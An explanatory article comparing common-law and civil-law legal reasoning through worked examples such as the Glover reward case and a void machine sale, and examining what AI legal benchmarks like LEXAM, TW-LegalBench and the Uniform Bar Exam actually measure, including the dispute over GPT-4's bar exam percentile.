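# Evaluating AI legal reasoning across common law and civil law traditions

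## Legal traditions and how AI legal tests work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer legal questions for lawyers, businesses and people who cannot afford a lawyer. Researchers measure the quality of the answers and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The best-known legal tests come from the United States and include the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks in English. But Germany, Japan, Brazil and most other countries belong to a different legal tradition from the United States, and a few places, such as Quebec and Louisiana, combine the two. How well a US score predicts a model's competence in these places depends on how the traditions differ and what the tests measure.

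### Common law, civil law and mixed jurisdictions

Common law grew out of English law and treats past court decisions, or precedents, as a main source of law. Under the principle of *stare decisis* ("let the decision stand"), a higher court's ruling binds lower courts in the same or closely similar cases. Civil law, the tradition of continental Europe, Latin America and much of Asia, descends from Roman law. Its primary sources are statutes and above all codes, which set out a whole field such as contract or inheritance in systematic order. In a 1999 essay comparing the two systems, US federal trial judge Peter Messitte traces part of the difference to politics, saying that England never embraced the French revolutionary view that judges should only apply the law as the legislature declares it.

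Lawyers in common-law countries also use "civil law" to mean the non-criminal law that governs disputes between private parties. This meaning, as in a "civil case" in Chicago, is unrelated to the legal tradition that comes from Roman law.

A jurisdiction is a territory with its own body of law, such as a country, state or province. Mixed jurisdictions combine common law and civil law. Tetley, in *Nationalism in a Mixed Jurisdiction and the Importance of Language*, separates those with a civil code, such as Quebec and Louisiana, from those where the civil-law element is uncodified, such as Scotland and South Africa. Louisiana's code still governs private law there, which is why the UIC Law Library's *A Bit of Legal History II* classes the United States as mixed. *Mixed Legal Systems . . . and the Myth of Pure Laws* points out that a purely factual test would make England, France and Germany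 mixed systems as well, and the category would then exclude almost no legal system.

A common-law lawyer with a new problem first looks for earlier decisions and compares their facts with the client's. If the facts match closely enough, the precedent governs. If they differ in a way that matters, the lawyer "distinguishes" the precedent by arguing that it does not apply. A civil-law lawyer first looks for the code article that covers the problem, breaks it into its elements, or conditions, and checks the facts against each one, a step called subsumption. If the facts satisfy every element, the legal consequence in the article follows.

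### One reward claim under both methods

In June 1946 two men murdered a pharmacist in Washington, D.C. A local post of the Jewish War Veterans offered $500 for information resulting in the arrest and conviction of the killers, and a newspaper printed the notice on June 7. On June 11 the police questioned Mary Glover, whose daughter was the girlfriend of one of the suspects. She gave them the names and addresses of several relatives, and officers found the suspect at the first address they visited, in South Carolina. Glover didn't hear about the reward until June 12, so it could not have been her reason for giving the information. After the convictions she sued for the money.

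Clagett (1949) wrote the appeal opinion in *Glover v. Jewish War Veterans of United States*, which rejected Glover's claim to a $500 reward because she had not known of the offer. He reasoned that courts treat private rewards as a matter of contract, and that nobody can accept an offer without knowing of it. He cited a leading treatise, the Restatement of Contracts (a summary of US contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body) and decisions from seven states. One was the Texas case *S. H. Broadnax v. A. L. Ledbetter*, in which the defendant had attacked a claim to another $500 reward because the claimant did not allege any knowledge of the offer. Decisions from Nevada and Kentucky pointed the other way, but Clagett distinguished them because most such cases concerned government rewards and rested on the theory that a government benefits equally whether or not the informant knew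 of the offer. State rulings on this point did not bind a court in the District of Columbia, so he was free to choose, and he adopted the majority rule as the better reasoned. He added that the rule fitted this case especially well because Glover had only answered questions from the police.

A German lawyer would start with section 657 of the civil code. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, it obliges anyone who publicly offers a reward for an act to pay the person who performs it, "even if that person did not act with a view to the promise". The section requires a public notice, a reward for an act or an outcome, and a claimant who did the act. The newspaper notice and the $500 satisfy the first two requirements. Whether Glover "did the act" is open to argument, because the offer covered both killers, the police already had the other man, and someone else had given them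 her daughter's friend's name. Under section 660, if several people contributed to the outcome, the promisor must divide the reward at its reasonable discretion, and a court can intervene if the division is manifestly inequitable. Glover's ignorance of the offer, which decided the case in Washington, does not matter under section 657, so she would probably receive the reward or a share of it.

Article 1944 of Louisiana's civil code, *Offer of reward made to the public* (Louisiana State Legislature, 1984), makes a public reward binding on the person who offers it, even if the person who performs the requested act did not know of the offer. A question about "US law" on rewards therefore has two correct answers, depending on the state.

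The two methods also give different weight to outside authority. *Footballers, Lost Dogs and Reward Promises* (2024) examines a reward dispute that reached a Los Angeles court in 2021 and builds the solution from English, American and Australian law. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, describes a general trend in which common-law courts frequently consider decisions from other courts, while civil-law courts generally do not find them persuasive. Civil-law courts do, however, often treat scholarly commentary as authoritative, whereas a common-law judge may quote a treatise, as Clagett did, but has no duty to follow it.

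### Statutes in America, precedents in Europe

Both American and civil-law courts work with legislation and earlier decisions, so the contrast between the traditions is easy to overstate. Messitte notes that legislatures make most US law today. Congress has enacted a tax code, and state legislatures have adopted uniform codes in criminal and commercial law. Many of these statutes restate what courts had already decided, and later rulings on their meaning also become a source of law. In many civil-law countries, lower courts tend to follow higher ones, although they have no legal duty to. The reward sections of the German code leave a court to decide when a division is "manifestly inequitable", which fits poorly with the Federal Judicial Center's description of civil-law legislation as designed to cover every eventuality, with no perceived need for extensive judicial interpretation.

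The distance between the traditions also varies by field. In the National Jurist's *6 important lessons about America's judicial system*, the comparative lawyer William Ewald attributes the division into two families to scholars' focus on codes and private law. The division suits contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) but fits tax or criminal law much less well. Some steps of legal reasoning are the same everywhere. *LEXAM* (2025), a benchmark of Swiss law exams, describes these as identifying the legal issue in the facts, determining the relevant rule and applying it.

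Because of that overlap, a US test may measure a skill that also applies in other legal systems, depending on which parts of US law it samples. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, examines this in two US-based tests. The tort questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test with a law section, present hypothetical facts to compare with earlier cases. LegalBench includes some statutory tasks, such as calculating the tax someone owes, but they make up a relatively small share. US tests thus seem to put relatively little weight on applying statutes, the skill a civil-law lawyer uses most.

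### How a legal benchmark works

Multiple choice is the easiest format to score. Chen and colleagues collected 16,493 questions from Taiwan's official examinations of 2020 to 2024, each with four options and one correct answer, and graded each model on the share it answered correctly. Guessing yields about 25% on such a test, so only scores above that are evidence of ability. *LEXAM* tested 26 models on its multiple-choice questions in 2025, and GPT-5 came first with 62.65%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 24.04%, which is no better than chance.

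A guesser gets a true/false question right half the time. *LEXAM* therefore groups two to five true/false statements into each question about which of them are correct, with four answer options. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. For a separate set of 385 questions, *LEXAM* offers 4, 8, 16 and then all 32 combinations as options, which lowers a guesser's expected score from 25% to about 3%. A model that does well with four options but badly with 32 was probably eliminating weak wrong answers more than applying the law.

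Essay questions are closer to legal work but harder to mark. Markers usually use a rubric, which lists the points an answer should contain. Chen and colleagues used 117 essay questions from the examinations for Taiwan's judges, prosecutors and lawyers, along with the official rubrics. They had each answer marked point by point because a single overall mark tends to be unstable. The Swiss benchmark has 2,841 open questions with reference answers. Counting the words a model's answer shares with the reference would be a simple but unreliable way to mark it, because a wrong answer can use the right vocabulary and a good one can use different words.

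Question format can reverse how two models rank. GPT-5-nano beat Llama-3.3-70B on *LEXAM*'s multiple-choice questions, 47% to 28%, but lost on the open questions, 27 to 41 out of 100.

Other tests give the model the facts of a real court case and compare the outcome it predicts with the court's decision. Chen and colleagues gathered 14,325 Taiwanese criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024. They kept only those with separate sections for the result, the facts and the reasoning, since a passage that mixes facts with reasoning may give the outcome away. Their test set holds five judgments from each of 107 crime categories, 535 in all, so that common offences do not outnumber rare ones. They score the type of verdict, the sentence and the statutes the model cites. A correct prediction alone is weak evidence of legal reasoning, because if courts convict most defendants, a model can score well by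 always predicting a conviction.

Contamination and retrieval come up with every test format. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. The Taiwanese and Zurich exams were both on public websites before the researchers collected them, so researchers can't rule out contamination in either benchmark. Retrieval means fetching legal texts and giving them to the model before it answers. In LawBench, a Chinese benchmark that Chen and colleagues discuss, models generally did better when given the relevant statute.

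A model grader is a language model that marks another model's answers. Because a grader may favour its own answers, Chen and colleagues averaged the marks given by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *LEXAM* team checked candidate graders against human experts and then took the lowest mark from a panel of three models.

### What has to carry over from a US score

A score is valid to the extent that it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A model's score on a US bar exam supports a conclusion about its performance on German or Brazilian law only if its knowledge, method of reasoning, command of the language and handling of sources all carry over, and each can fail to do so independently of the others.

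Knowledge means the content of the rules in force. A model that had learned the majority American rule on rewards would decide Mary Glover's claim correctly for Washington and wrongly for Munich. One of the Taiwanese multiple-choice questions isolates this kind of failure. A widowed parent gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million in cash. The official answer adds the business gift back into the estate, leaves out the study gift, and halves the total of NT$4.5 million, so the first son inherits NT$2.25 million. All 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested got it wrong, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eleven chose NT$1.5 million, which treats the two gifts alike. They may have done the arithmetic correctly, but they lacked the rule that distinguishes the gifts. Knowledge also becomes outdated. In tests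 on LawShift, a benchmark of amendments to Chinese criminal law, leading models fell back on the old provisions after the law had changed.

Method is the way of reasoning from a legal source to an answer, either by comparing the case with precedents or by applying the elements of a statutory article. Of the four, it is the most likely to transfer between the traditions because they share a common core, though civil-law reasoning depends more on exact statutory wording and on what an amendment changed.

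The effect of language on a model's performance is hard to separate from the effect of the law being tested. In the 2025 *LEXAM* tests, all groups of models did better on English-language courses than on German ones, and the gap was widest for small models. But they also did worse on questions of Swiss law than on international or generic ones. If the Swiss-law questions were mostly in German, the two gaps partly overlap. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects more cleanly by translating every multiple-choice question into English and Simplified Chinese, which changes the language but not the law. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the translations, which may have introduced errors.

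Sources are the authorities that a lawyer has to find, rely on and cite. A good answer may rest on several cases from other states in Washington, while in Munich it needs section 657. On the Taiwanese judgments, models predicted verdicts and sentences reasonably well but struggled to cite the exact articles, which suggests that they can reach a sound result without this skill. Retrieval can help with both sources and knowledge by putting the right text into the prompt. It helps much less with method, because a model given section 657 still has to work out whether Glover did the act.

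## Legal concepts that lack an equivalent in another system

A US bar question translated into German may depend on a concept that German law does not have. A German reader will still understand the facts, but the official answer may be wrong in Germany. Scholars of comparative law have long dealt with this problem. Their standard examples are consideration and the trust in common law, and the separation of a sale from the transfer of ownership in German law. Good faith and specific performance exist in both traditions but play a larger part in civil law.

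### Consideration

In the common law, a promise normally binds as a contract only if the other side gives or promises something in return, called consideration. The English case *Currie v Misa* (1875) defines it as a benefit to the person making the promise or a detriment to the person receiving it. Its value hardly matters. In *Chappell & Co v Nestlé* (1960), customers could buy a record for a small sum and three chocolate wrappers. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, counted the wrappers as part of the consideration, although Nestlé threw them away.

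In English law, a promise of a gift is not a contract, because the person making it gets nothing in return. Wu (2018), in *Separation and Abstraction in Property Transfers*, a comparison of English and Chinese law, points out that the phrase "gift contract" makes no sense in English law, while China's contract statute of the time had an article on gift contracts. English law does enforce a promise of a gift if it is made in a deed, which is a formal signed document. Promissory estoppel can also stop people from going back on a promise that someone else has relied on, but only as a defence, not as the basis for a claim.

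German law does not require consideration. A promise of a gift must be notarized under section 518 of the civil code, but for most other contracts agreement is enough. The practical result is often the same in both systems. An uncle who casually promises his niece €10,000 is not bound in England, because she gave no consideration, or in Germany, because the promise was not notarized.

In other cases the result differs. Suppose a creditor agrees to accept £600 in full settlement of an overdue debt of £1,000. Under the English rule in *Pinnel's Case* (1602), the creditor can still sue for the remaining £400 unless estoppel applies, because the debtor has given nothing new in return for the agreement. Under section 397 of the German Civil Code, an agreement to release the debtor ends the debt. A multiple-choice question on these facts therefore has a different correct answer under German law,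 even if the translation is perfect.

The word "consideration" can also mislead. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation of the German Civil Code, section 298 mentions a party who does not offer "the consideration demanded". This translates *Gegenleistung*, which means what one side owes in exchange for the other's performance. The term has nothing to do with whether a promise is binding, but a reader trained on American cases could easily mistake it for the common-law doctrine.

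### The trust

In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds property for the benefit of another (the beneficiary). The trustee has legal title and deals with outsiders as the owner. The beneficiary has equitable title, so called because a separate English court, the Court of Chancery, developed the rules of "equity" that protect it. If the trustee becomes insolvent, the trustee's personal creditors cannot take the trust property.

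Civil-law systems generally treat ownership as a single right and don't split it between trustee and beneficiary, as a common-law trust does. They can reach some of the same results by other means. France introduced the *fiducie* in 2007, under which a manager keeps the assets in a fund separate from their own, and China has a trust statute. It is harder to find an equivalent for the constructive trust, which an English court can impose even though nobody set out to create one, for example to reverse a transfer made by mistake. Wu argues that China should not import this device because it conflicts with Chinese law on unjust enrichment, meaning gains that a person has no legal ground to keep. A test question about a constructive trust may therefore have no counterpart in a civil-law country, even though a question about a family trust may have a close one.

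### Good faith and specific performance

Under section 242 of the German code, a debtor must perform as good faith (*Treu und Glauben*) requires, taking customary practice into account. German courts have built a large body of law on this one sentence, including duties to inform the other side and limits on the abusive use of rights. Other sections apply the same standard to particular situations. Section 307, for instance, makes a standard contract term ineffective if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party contrary to good faith. Article 1104 of the French civil code requires good faith in negotiating, forming and performing a contract (quoted in English in Engel 2024, *Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?*).

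English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords refused to enforce a duty to negotiate in good faith that one side claimed was implied in an agreement. English courts deal with unfair conduct through narrower doctrines such as misrepresentation and estoppel. In the US, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in large part, requires good faith in performing and enforcing a contract. A question about "the common-law position" on good faith is therefore too vague to have one answer.

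The English phrase "good faith" also describes a buyer who did not know that the seller had no right to sell. German lawyers call this *guter Glaube* and distinguish it from *Treu und Glauben*, but both are translated into English as "good faith".

Specific performance is a court order to do what the contract requires. Engel describes it as the default remedy in civil-law countries, where a bailiff can enforce the order if the losing party does not comply. The common-law default is expectation damages, a sum of money that puts the injured party where performance would have put them. Suppose a seller agrees to supply a machine for €10,000, the market price rises to €12,000, and the seller refuses to deliver. An English or American buyer can usually claim the €2,000 difference and buy elsewhere, while a German buyer can insist on delivery.

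Common-law courts usually award damages and order performance only when money is an inadequate substitute, as with land or a unique painting. German law starts from a right to performance, though a buyer may prefer damages if a replacement is easy to find. This difference affects how lawyers think about a claim. Maier-Lohmann (2024), in *Property in Goods and the CISG*, notes that English lawyers distinguish between owing the price and having a remedy to claim it, a distinction that a lawyer trained only in civil law would generally not understand. Under section 433(2) of the German Civil Code, the seller can sue for the price because the buyer owes it.

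### A void sale and an insolvent buyer

German law treats buying a newspaper as several transactions. Under the separation principle (*Trennungsprinzip*), the contract of sale only obliges the seller to transfer the goods and the buyer to pay. Ownership passes through delivery and a separate agreement that it should pass, under section 929 of the German Civil Code. Under the abstraction principle (*Abstraktionsprinzip*), this transfer remains valid even if the sale is not. As Sadowski writes in *The Abstraction Principle and the Separation Principle in German Law*, the buyer becomes the owner despite the void sale.

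*Transfer of Title (Movable Goods)* (Ferrari, 2012) traces to the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny the German rule that the transfer of ownership is separate from the sale and can be valid even if the sale is not. One purpose was to make trade safer, because people who deal with the buyer do not have to worry about defects in an earlier contract. Critics reply that nobody transfers property for its own sake, and that ordinary buyers and sellers think of a cash purchase as a single act. Austria and Switzerland also require delivery, but ownership passes there only if the sale is valid.

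The difference matters most when the buyer runs out of money. Suppose a seller delivers a machine worth €10,000 under a void contract. The buyer has paid nothing and still has the machine when it becomes insolvent. The insolvency administrator can pay ordinary creditors 10% of what they are owed.

If ownership has passed to the buyer, the machine belongs to the estate. The seller has a claim for unjust enrichment but must share the estate with the other creditors, and receives 10% of €10,000, or €1,000. If the seller still owns the machine, it is not part of the estate, and the seller takes back the machine itself, worth €10,000.

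The €9,000 difference comes from the other creditors. Suppose the estate is worth €100,000 including the machine, and creditors' claims total €1,000,000 including the seller's. Each creditor receives 10% of their claim. If the seller removes the machine, €90,000 remains to cover €990,000 of claims, so the others receive about 9.1%. Together they lose €9,000, the same amount the seller gains.

In Germany, the starting rule gives the seller €1,000. In the German Law Archive's *Insolvency Statute* (2024), an English version of the insolvency code, section 38 defines ordinary creditors and section 47 covers "separation", the right of owners to remove their property from the estate. After a void sale, the seller is normally an ordinary creditor under section 38.

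This depends on why the sale is void. A seller who typed the wrong price can cancel the sale for mistake, but the typing error did not affect the later agreement to transfer ownership, so the buyer remains the owner. A seller with severe dementia lacks the capacity for either transaction, so both are void, the seller still owns the machine, and section 47 applies. German lawyers call this *Fehleridentität*, or identity of defect. Ferrari explains that this is not a true exception to abstraction, because the defect voids each transaction separately. The parties can create a real exception by making the transfer conditional on a valid sale. Some lawyers would also make an exception under section 139 when the parties clearly meant the two transactions to be valid only together, but others doubt that the section can apply here.

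In France, the sale itself transfers ownership of a specific object, even before delivery, so an invalid sale transfers nothing. French Business Law's *Article 1178* translates the civil code's rule that an annulled contract "is deemed never to have existed", which means the seller can reclaim the object. But French nullity is not automatic. A judge has to declare it unless both parties agree to it, so the English word "void" is a loose translation.

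The French seller must also act quickly, because Article L. 624-9 of the commercial code gives owners only three months from publication of the insolvency judgment to reclaim movable goods. French lawyers disagree about what happens to the ownership of those who miss the deadline. Courts and writers have described it as ownership that has no effect against the insolvency proceedings. Théron attacks this idea as a legal monster in *Combattre un monstre juridique*, and argues that the owner remains an owner and the deadline affects only the right to reclaim the goods from the debtor. A French seller who can claim only money is in much the same position as a German one. The Cour de cassation (2022), France's highest court for private disputes, refused priority in insolvency to a claim for restitution after an annulled sale in a judgment of 15 June 2022.

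The English answer is contested. The settled rule is that ownership under a contract of sale passes when the parties intend it to (Atmaz Al-Sibaie, 2025, *Contractual Transfers of Title*). The classic authority on void sales is *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878). Alfred Blenkarn rented a room in Wood Street, London, and ordered handkerchiefs on credit from the linen makers Lindsay. He signed his letters so that they seemed to come from Blenkiron & Co, a respectable firm in the same street. Lindsay sent the goods, and Blenkarn resold them to Cundy, an innocent buyer, without paying Lindsay. The House of Lords held that Lindsay had no contract with Blenkarn and still owned the handkerchiefs, so Cundy was liable to Lindsay.

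On the usual reading of *Cundy*, a void sale transfers nothing, so the seller of the machine gets it back. Swadling rejects that reading in *The Proprietary Consequences of Fraud* (2024). He argues that Lindsay kept ownership of the handkerchiefs because Lindsay had addressed them to Blenkiron & Co and so never validly delivered them to Blenkarn. In *Stocks v Wilson* (1913), ownership passed even though a statute had made the contract void. If Swadling is right, the seller lost ownership by knowingly delivering the machine to this buyer, as would happen in Germany.

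Wu counts four views among English property lawyers, ranging from the view that the transfer always depends on a valid contract to the view that it never does. Wu prefers the second but accepts that most lawyers are closer to the first. Even if ownership passed, a court might protect the seller in the insolvency by imposing a constructive trust, at least where the problem was a mistake or undue influence. Swadling denies that fraud creates such a trust. The English seller therefore probably recovers the machine, but a careful answer would explain the dispute.

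| | Who owns the machine? | What the seller gets | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The buyer | €1,000 | The seller keeps ownership if the same defect affects the transfer, or if the transfer was conditional on a valid sale |
| France | The seller, once the sale is annulled | The machine | The seller must reclaim it within three months |
| England | Probably the seller | Probably the machine | Some lawyers think ownership passes on delivery, and a trust may then protect the seller |

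The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods unifies much of sales law, but it does not cover the transfer of ownership, so national differences on that point remain. Maier-Lohmann adds that parties to a contract under the convention face widely differing national insolvency laws.

### Functional comparison and its critics

Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz wrote the standard textbook account of how to compare such rules, *An Introduction to Comparative Law*. Their method, functional comparison, starts with a practical problem rather than a legal term. A researcher who asks how German law decides which promises to enforce will find the rule about notaries, which they would miss by asking whether Germany has consideration. Zweigert also proposed a presumption that developed legal systems solve the same problems with similar results, so a researcher who finds no equivalent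 abroad should first suspect that the question was too narrow.

Michaels (2006), in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, calls the method's name a triple misnomer, because there are several functional methods, some have little to do with functions, and some are hardly methods. He also asks how anyone knows which problem a rule solves. Tort law, for example, might exist to compensate victims, deter wrongdoing or express a society's values. And some problems are not universal. A country without capital markets, for example, has no need to protect shareholders.

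Critics say the presumption of similarity encourages researchers to confirm their expectations, favours similarity over difference, and strips away the cultural detail that makes legal systems different. Michaels answers by narrowing the claim to equivalence for a single purpose. Tort law and accident insurance, for example, both compensate victims but differ in almost everything else, including how far they deter carelessness. Michaels therefore considers the method strong for understanding and comparing laws but weak for deciding which is better or for unifying them.

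The machine example supports this narrower version. French law and probably English law give one answer on whether the seller gets the machine back from the insolvent buyer, and German law gives another. The results group differently if the buyer resold the machine before the insolvency to someone who knew nothing of the void sale. In Germany the new buyer keeps it, because the first buyer was the owner. In France the new buyer generally keeps it too, under a separate rule that protects people who take possession of movable goods in good faith. In England, on the usual reading of *Cundy*, the new buyer loses. The French result therefore matches the English one on the first question and the German one on the second. A reader could not have predicted both results from either the label "civil law" or a general presumption of similarity.

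In *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’*, Pierre Legrand (1997) disputes the idea that one country can take over another's rule. The article opens with a passage from the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote that comparison should identify what is individual in each development and not look for parallels. As Foljanty (2015) summarises Legrand's argument, a legal norm has its meaning only within the culture and history around it, so a rule reformulated in a new country becomes a fundamentally different rule. In a later work, *Foreign Law, the Comparatist, and Culture*, Legrand treats place as part of what a law means and not merely as its setting.

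German law offers some support for this. *Limits of Legal Transplants* describes the abstraction principle as itself the product of an imperfect transplant, and argues that borrowing a rule without fully understanding its original context can have confusing results. The meaning of a term in English law can also depend on the law around it. In the machine example, "void" cannot be understood without the English rules on delivery, trusts and insolvency.

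There are good replies to Legrand's strongest claim. Even within one country, a ban on cocaine means something different to a small dealer than to the neighbours or the police. If such differences made comparison impossible, it would be hard to say that the country had one law on cocaine. Courts also have to apply foreign law in cross-border disputes, which they could not do if outsiders were unable to understand it. Michaels accepts that law is embedded in culture but defends the outsider's perspective as different from the insider's and not necessarily worse.

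Others try to combine the approaches. Max-EuP's *Comparative Law* (2012) describes one attempt based on "legal paradigms", culturally specific ways of reaching functionally equivalent solutions. *Methodology of Comparative Legal Research* proposes a toolbox of methods rather than a single fixed one. In *Conceptual Comparisons*, Brand attributes functionalism's continued dominance mainly to a lack of competitors. But functionalism has a practical advantage for writing test questions, because researchers can give the same facts to lawyers in several countries.

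### Translated, matched and locally written questions

A translated question keeps its correct answer only if it still tests the original law. The Taiwanese exam questions that Chen and colleagues translated do, but if a test developer translates a US exam to measure knowledge of German law, the original answer key is unreliable. Some answers reverse, as with the creditor who accepts £600. Others give the right result for the wrong reason. The uncle in Munich is not bound by his promise, but the option "no, because there was no consideration" is still wrong. A question about a constructive trust may have no correct option.

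Both sides of the dispute over method would reject that use of translation, but they would replace it with different tests. Functional comparison leads to matched questions, which describe a practical problem without legal terms and ask how each country's law would solve it. Engel explains that comparative lawyers like identical cases because different doctrines often lead to similar outcomes, so a difference in doctrine alone proves little. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) built the scenarios in *Place Matters* on this principle, and the CrossLex benchmark also uses functional comparison.

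Matched questions still need a separate answer key from lawyers in each country. The same facts can also be much harder in one country than in another. German students learn the abstraction principle early, so the void sale of the machine is a textbook problem for them, but in England it raises a dispute that specialists have not settled. A model may therefore score higher on the German version because the question is easier, not because the model is better at German law. Under Michaels's narrower version of equivalence, a question matches two legal systems only on the problem it describes, so a benchmark that covered only the insolvent buyer would miss the difference between France and England over resold goods.

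Legrand's position leads to questions that local lawyers write about local law, in the local language, without matching them to questions from other countries. These can cover concepts that a matched test would leave out, such as *Fehleridentität* or the constructive trust. However, scores from different countries are no longer comparable. If a model gets 80% on a German exam and 60% on an English one, the English exam may just be harder. Such tests can still rank models within a country, which is enough for a Munich law firm choosing between two models.

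## What US bar exam and LegalBench scores measure

The Uniform Bar Exam and LegalBench are both American tests in English, but they measure different abilities. Four-fifths of the marks on the bar exam come from questions that candidates answer from memory of American rules. LegalBench mostly tests how well a model reads legal documents, and only 5 of its 162 tasks test recall of the law. A LegalBench score is therefore more likely than a bar exam score to predict performance in Germany or Japan, though LegalBench leaves out much of what lawyers there do.

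### The Uniform Bar Exam

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the Uniform Bar Exam, and 41 US jurisdictions took part in late 2025. NCBE's *About the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* (2025) lists the exam's three parts. The Multistate Bar Examination has 200 multiple-choice questions and lasts six hours, the Multistate Essay Examination has six 30-minute essays, and the Multistate Performance Test has two 90-minute practical tasks. The multiple-choice part counts for 50% of the score, the essays 30% and the performance test 20%, and NCBE reports the total on a 400-point scale. Each jurisdiction marks its own candidates' written answers and sets its own pass mark.

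Of the 200 multiple-choice questions, 175 count towards the score, with 25 each on civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, real property, and torts. The other 25 are being tried out for future exams. Until July 2026, the additional subjects covered by the essays included family law, trusts and estates, secured transactions, and conflict of laws, the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a cross-border dispute. NCBE then removed all four from the essays and moved family law and trusts and estates to the performance test.

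NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE* tells candidates to apply "generally accepted fundamental legal principles" unless a question states otherwise, and NCBE's *Instructions for Taking the MEE* (2017) require the same in the essays. Candidates therefore do not answer under the law of their own state. A question based on Mary Glover's reward would presumably follow the majority American rule, even if the candidate planned to practise in a state with the opposite rule. The essay instructions also tell candidates that their reasoning counts for more than their conclusion.

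The performance test, by contrast, gives candidates a File with the facts and a Library with the legal authorities. NCBE's *Instructions MPT 2023* (2023) sets the client's problem in Franklin, a fictitious state with its own courts, so candidates cannot answer from memory of its law. They still need to know how precedent works in American courts, including that decisions from the neighbouring fictitious state of Columbia do not bind Franklin's courts.

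### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and advertised a bar exam score "around the top 10% of test takers". The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito had tested the model on the exam with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, GPT-4 scored 297 on the July 2022 exam, well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. OpenAI reported 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written parts.

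The percentile had much weaker support than the score. NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found a possible source in a footnote to an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which relied on an unnamed "percentile chart from a recent exam administration". The best-known such charts came from Illinois, which published them until it adopted the uniform exam in July 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

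February candidates are a poor comparison group because most of them failed in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. The median score, converted to the uniform exam's scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. On the latest July chart, GPT-4 drops to about the 68th percentile. Repeat takers also make up about 23% of July candidates nationally, so Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would compare with first-timers alone.

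Because no public table of first-time takers' scores exists, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* models them as a normal (bell-shaped) curve. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice part. NCBE scales the written parts to match, so Martínez assumed the same average there, for a total of 287.6. The paper calculates the standard deviation of total scores from New York's pass mark and pass rate as σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the average total, and z is the standard normal value with the share of failing candidates below it. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which on this curve is higher than roughly 62% of first-time takers' scores.

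| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

On the written parts, GPT-4 falls from the 42nd percentile among first-time takers to the 15th among those who passed. To make the second comparison, Martínez removed every written score below 135, which on the assumed curve is about 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 had beaten 42 of every 100 first-timers, including those 31, so it beats only about 11 of the remaining 69. For the whole exam, the paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results give the 45th.

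Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 but questioned the essay score. According to Tech Brew (2024), the original team compared GPT-4's essays with "good answers" from a Maryland bar exam and did not use trained graders following the official guidelines. Katz and Bommarito told reporters they stood by their conclusions and the 90th percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. They also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version. Their draft had mentioned the percentile only in a footnote.

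Martínez is more convincing about the percentile, because comparing GPT-4 with a group made up mostly of people who have failed before reveals little about how it compares with lawyers in general. But GPT-4 almost certainly passed. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice section, so it would still have reached Arizona's passing score of 273 if its written score had been 115 instead of 140.

Passing the bar exam shows less about legal practice than it seems to. Martínez argues that the exam's general principles do not match the law of any US jurisdiction, so knowing them is not the same as knowing the law a practising lawyer needs. This is true of contracts, torts and property, where each state has its own rules, but not of constitutional law, where the questions concern law in force nationwide. A bar score is therefore an uncertain guide to knowledge of contract law in Ohio, and a much weaker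 guide to knowledge of contract law in Bavaria.

### Newer results and a new exam

On a certification exam in US privacy law, GPT-5 scored 93.4% in August 2025, and all the largest models exceeded the 83.3% that marks a definite pass. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) attributes these results to how easy it is to find US legal texts for training. Most models did worst on state privacy law, where only Claude scored in the upper 70s and a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters scored 35.7%. The models were therefore weaker on the law of individual states, even within one country and one language.

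In March 2026 the legal AI company Descrybe gave 200 multistate bar questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and checked whether each model found the right rule and applied it properly. LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that Descrybe's own product did best. Descrybe published the test to launch that product, so the ranking deserves little weight. Descrybe was looking for fluent, confident answers that apply the wrong legal standard. That error matters more here than the ranking, and a client would find it hard to notice.

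AI models' grades on law school exams have improved little recently. Professors at the University of Maryland marked OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students in 2025, and it earned grades from A+ to B. A year later, GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. Part of the reason may be that a model that already gets an A+ in some courses cannot score higher in them.

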